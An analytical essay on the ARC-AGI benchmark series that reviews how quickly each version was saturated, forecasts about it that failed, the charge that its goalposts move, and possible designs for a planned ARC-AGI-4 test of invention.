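ARC Prize describes its benchmark series as a measure of the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It never meant a single version to settle whether a model is AGI. Each version collects tasks that people can do and current models can't. When models catch up, ARC Prize looks for new tasks that meet this standard, and it will accept that AGI has arrived when nobody can create more of them.

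### What a gap at launch means

Top models scored below 5% around the launch of ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, and below 1% at the launch of ARC-AGI-3. These scores are weak evidence of how capable the models were overall, because the designers were looking for things models couldn't do.

Suppose people can solve 1,000 kinds of puzzle, one model can solve 990 of them, and another can solve only 100. If a designer builds a separate test for each model from ten kinds that model can't solve, both models will score 0%, although the weaker one is much further behind people. If the weaker model then learns the ten kinds on its test, its score will jump to 100%, but it will still be unable to solve 890 others.

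The foundation selects less mechanically than in the example. For ARC-AGI-2, it removed tasks from the evaluation sets if old programs had solved them, and for ARC-AGI-3 it chose a format it expected to require new abilities. But the human results have the same role as in the example. They qualify a task for the collection by showing that some people can do it, which is all the two-solver rule checks.

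Only the third version came with a criterion for beating it based on human performance. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a system beats the benchmark if it matches human action efficiency on games it has never seen, averaged across all the private games. Astra played the 55 semi-private games. The other 55 private games are reserved for the offline competition, so nobody has tested a leading commercial model against the full criterion.

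### How long each version lasted

The versions have lasted for shorter and shorter periods, but the exact lifetimes depend on the score that counts as the end.

| Version | Release | Best score reaches about 85% | Best score reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | December 2024, after about 5 years | June 2026 at the latest, after less than 7 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | early 2026, after less than a year | September 2026, after 17 months |
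| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | March 2026 | September 2026, after 5 months | September 2026, after 5 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | not by November 2026 | not by November 2026 |

TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) dates the second version's saturation a few months too early, even by the 85% standard. It says the version "saturated" when coding agents improved in November and December 2025, but the best verified score that December was only 54%.

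General progress in AI explains part of the pattern. Large language models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so the first version seems to have lasted until developers invented reasoning models. The later versions came out after that. Models reached 95% on all three versions less than 21 months after the o3 preview in December 2024. ARC-AGI-1 may therefore have lasted so long mainly because it came out long before the method that solved it.

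ARC-AGI also drew more attention. The 2020 competition offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams, and ARC Prize counts 118 teams at the 2022 contest. Faisal reports that in 2026 the prize pool was $2 million and 8,466 teams entered. The large companies' interest probably mattered more. During 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind began reporting ARC-AGI scores when they released models, which gave them a reason to improve those scores. Some of their effort may have gone into practice on similar puzzles, as the foundation suspects.

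The test set-up affects the third version most. OpenAI's best official score rose 92 points between July and September. About 55 of those points came from the new model with the standard harness, and the other 37 came from switching to the provider adapter. The split would look different if the adapter had come before the new model.

ARC-AGI-3's scoring also makes progress look sudden. A model that finishes only the first two levels of every six-level game, using twice the baseline number of moves, scores 3.6%. The scores below 1% in the spring therefore couldn't show how close the models were to playing well.

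Three versions are too few to separate these causes, because the puzzles, the scoring, the companies' incentives and the models all changed at about the same time. The foundation could isolate the effect of the set-up by running older models with the adapter, but it can't tell how much practice went into the newer models.

### Forecasts that failed

After Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached about 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in early 2026, one observer predicted that no model would ever score above 95%. Because so many people had failed many of the tasks, the observer reasoned that those tasks might have several valid answers or depend on an idea that a solver finds only by luck. GPT-6 scored exactly 95.0% in September, and GPT-6.2 disproved the prediction in November with 95.8%, a difference of one task on the 120-task test. The observer had wrongly taken low human scores as a sign that the highest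 achievable score was also low.

The foundation has misjudged the pace too, most clearly when it expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI. In December 2025, ARC Prize wrote that closing the remaining accuracy gap on the older formats was mainly an engineering problem, but that closing the efficiency gap still needed science and new ideas. The claim about accuracy held up well, since commercial models reached 85% on ARC-AGI-2 within a few months. A year later, four teams had also passed 85% within the competition's tight computing budget, so any new ideas this required came quickly.

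Chollet's original forecast was more accurate. In 2019 he supposed that existing methods couldn't easily solve his puzzles, and the best competition score was still only 30% in 2023.

The failed forecasts here all underestimated the models. But there are only a handful of them, and they are easy to remember because they failed, so they don't show that forecasters generally underestimate models.

### Do the goalposts move?

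A sceptic could say that no result on the current version would convince the foundation that a model is AGI, because even a model that passes will face another version. The headline of Push to Talk's interview with two members of the ARC team, *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, even presents the conclusion of ARC-AGI-3 as decided in advance.

The foundation replies that the gap is "definitionally a moving target". The foundation has at least not broken a promise. Chollet stated the stopping rule in December 2024, before ARC-AGI-2 existed, and the foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

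The asymmetry is also logically sound. A single kind of task that people find easy and a model can't learn is enough to show that the model falls short of AGI as the foundation defines it. Matching people on one benchmark doesn't show that a model has reached AGI, because it may still fail at other such tasks. The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs* quotes the foundation as saying, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI."

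People who say that AGI has arrived have been vaguer. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, and Greg Brockman both said so after Astra's release. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

But the foundation's procedure could probably never show that a model has reached "human level". Read literally, the stopping rule can't be satisfied, because every solver sometimes fails. If a model fails 1% of tasks at random, a designer who tries 10,000 candidate tasks will find about 100 failures, and the model scores 0% on a test made of those. The same problem applies to people. The average participant in the ARC-AGI-2 study failed about 40% of the evaluation tasks, and at least two others had solved each of those. A test built from one participant's failures would show a "residual gap" between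 that person and human level.

The rule makes more sense if a failure counts only when the model also fails new tasks of the same kind. Even then, someone has to decide when to stop looking for failures. The foundation could commit in advance to writing, say, 300 new kinds of task and checking that most people can solve them. If a model solved all 300, the foundation could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the tasks these designers might invent are beyond the model. That wouldn't cover tasks the designers would never think of, but it would give the search an end point. The foundation doesn't appear to have set such a limit.

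The foundation's position would also look weaker if it could find gaps only in tasks that are hard for people. Its figures show signs of this. People needed ten times as long for a task in the second version as in the first, and they finished fewer than half of their attempts at the third version's public games. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because a game has many levels and a puzzle has one or a few grids. But if fewer and fewer people can do the tasks that models still fail, the gap is closing by the foundation's own rule. A new puzzle that nearly everyone solves in a minute and every leading model fails would be good evidence that it isn't closing.

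### ARC-AGI-4 and the invention of new ideas

In September 2026, the foundation wrote that it was exploring how to test "open-ended innovation" and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. According to Faisal's report on the December results, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 to test for an "invention gap", using tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. No sample tasks, scoring rules or human results appear to be public yet.

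ARC Prize has long regarded invention as uniquely human, and *ARC-AGI Series*, its general introduction to the benchmarks, states that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery". The mathematical results of 2026 make this hard to maintain unless innovation is defined narrowly. According to Faisal, the foundation says AI can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them. It places the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in that category, and says that such results draw on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3: exploration, memory, planning and working out goals.

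Answering a question is different from thinking of one worth asking, but a definition of invention that excludes proving the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to do for more than 150 years, also excludes most of what human researchers do. The charge of moving the goalposts is more convincing here than for the earlier versions, unless the foundation says before testing what would count as an invention.

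Keeping the tasks easy for people will also be difficult. Other tests of innovation use professional work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reports early results from one such test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval, and concludes that AI can't do this yet. Most people couldn't do AI research either, so a model's failure there doesn't reveal the kind of gap ARC-AGI measures.

None of the existing human baselines carries over well to tasks that require new ideas. If nine in ten people produce nothing new on a task, the typical result is zero, and a model with one modest idea beats the typical person. The two-solver rule doesn't fit either, because two people independently having the same idea suggests that it isn't very new. The best human inventions would set a high standard, but models have been trained on books that describe them.

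A more promising approach is to count an idea as new if it goes beyond what the solver was given, even if someone has had it before. In a game, for example, players could build a device from unfamiliar parts and be ranked by how well it works, with no answer fixed in advance. The foundation could give a large random group of adults the same number of attempts as the model and publish the full distribution of scores, including the share of people who built nothing that worked. It could then compare the model with the people who succeeded, much as ARC-AGI-3 uses the median of those who finished a level.

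The drawback is that players can see how well they are doing in a game like this, and models are already strongest where they can check their results. If human judges rated the ideas instead, the test would be closer to real invention, but the score would depend on the judges' taste. The judges would also have to rate the ideas without knowing which came from people and which from models.
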